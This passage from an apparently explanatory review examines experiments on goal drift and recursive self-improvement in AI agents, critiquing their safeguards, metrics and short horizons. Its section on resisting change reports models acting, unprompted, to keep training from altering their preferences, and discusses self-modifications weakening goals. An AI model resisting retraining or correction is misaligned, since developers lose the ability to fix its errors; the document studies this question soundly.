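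The average drift was low partly because the process stopped whenever the index passed its threshold. Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same process without safeguards, so they can't show how much the safeguards helped. They also state in one place that 27.5% of tasks converged and in another that 91.5% did.

Drift rose in the early cycles and levelled off by about the third to fifth. This could mean that the goal settled after some risky early changes, or that the model made its biggest corrections first and then only polished its answers, so the experiment provides little evidence for or against the early-error thesis. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that an index measuring distance from the starting model can't detect a fault that was there from the start.

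### When a model resists a change

In some tests, models have acted to keep training from changing their preferences, without being told to. This supports the expectation that systems will protect their goals, and suggests they can start doing so without superhuman intelligence or an explicit utility function. It is also a challenge for the view that systems will outgrow errors in their early goals, since these models were defending preferences that training had given them.

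However, a model that resists its developers may still judge its own modifications badly. It might recognise an announced plan to retrain it as a threat to one of its preferences, yet save a note that weakens that preference because the note looks like a useful lesson about software. No experiment has compared resistance to developers with judgement of self-modifications in the same model. If a model protected itself only against obvious threats, its resistance would do little to prevent early errors and could make them harder to correct.

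### Why the main question remains untested

None of these experiments gave a system free control over its own goals. In the investment tests, people wrote the goal into the prompt and only they could change it. For the self-improving coding agents, people chose the tasks and scores that defined success. The agents studied by Shao and colleagues could change their notes, tools or weights, but the experiments measured refusals and unsafe actions rather than goals. A system may stop refusing requests without any change in its final goal, if it pursues anything consistently enough to have one.

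The experiments are also short. Pu and colleagues compare 15 self-edits by SICA with two training cycles in a system called MASS and 100 rounds of search in Hyperagents. These units are not equivalent, and none of the experiments comes close to the long chain of increasingly capable successors that worries theorists.

A direct test of the early-error thesis would need a weak system with a lasting goal that it could alter by mistake. Researchers would ask the system to predict the effect of each change, let it make the changes it approved, and then make it more capable. They could then offer to let it restore the original goal. If it understood the mistake and still refused, that would be much stronger evidence for the thesis than a safety score that falls after three rounds. To test the outgrowing thesis, researchers would have to make a system more capable without also training its goal,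 and no current training method clearly does this.

Pu and colleagues recommend comparing the old and new versions of an improvement method by starting both from the same point, with equal resources, and following the systems that each produces. Such comparisons are rare even for ordinary performance. They cite a review of 114 studies, 26 of which were labelled as recursive self-improvement and claimed to have improved the improvement method itself. Only four of those 26 compared the old and new methods from the same starting point with equal budgets. In the six systems they examined most closely for this purpose, the evidence for gains in capability was more direct than the evidence that safety constraints and human intervention still worked afterwards.
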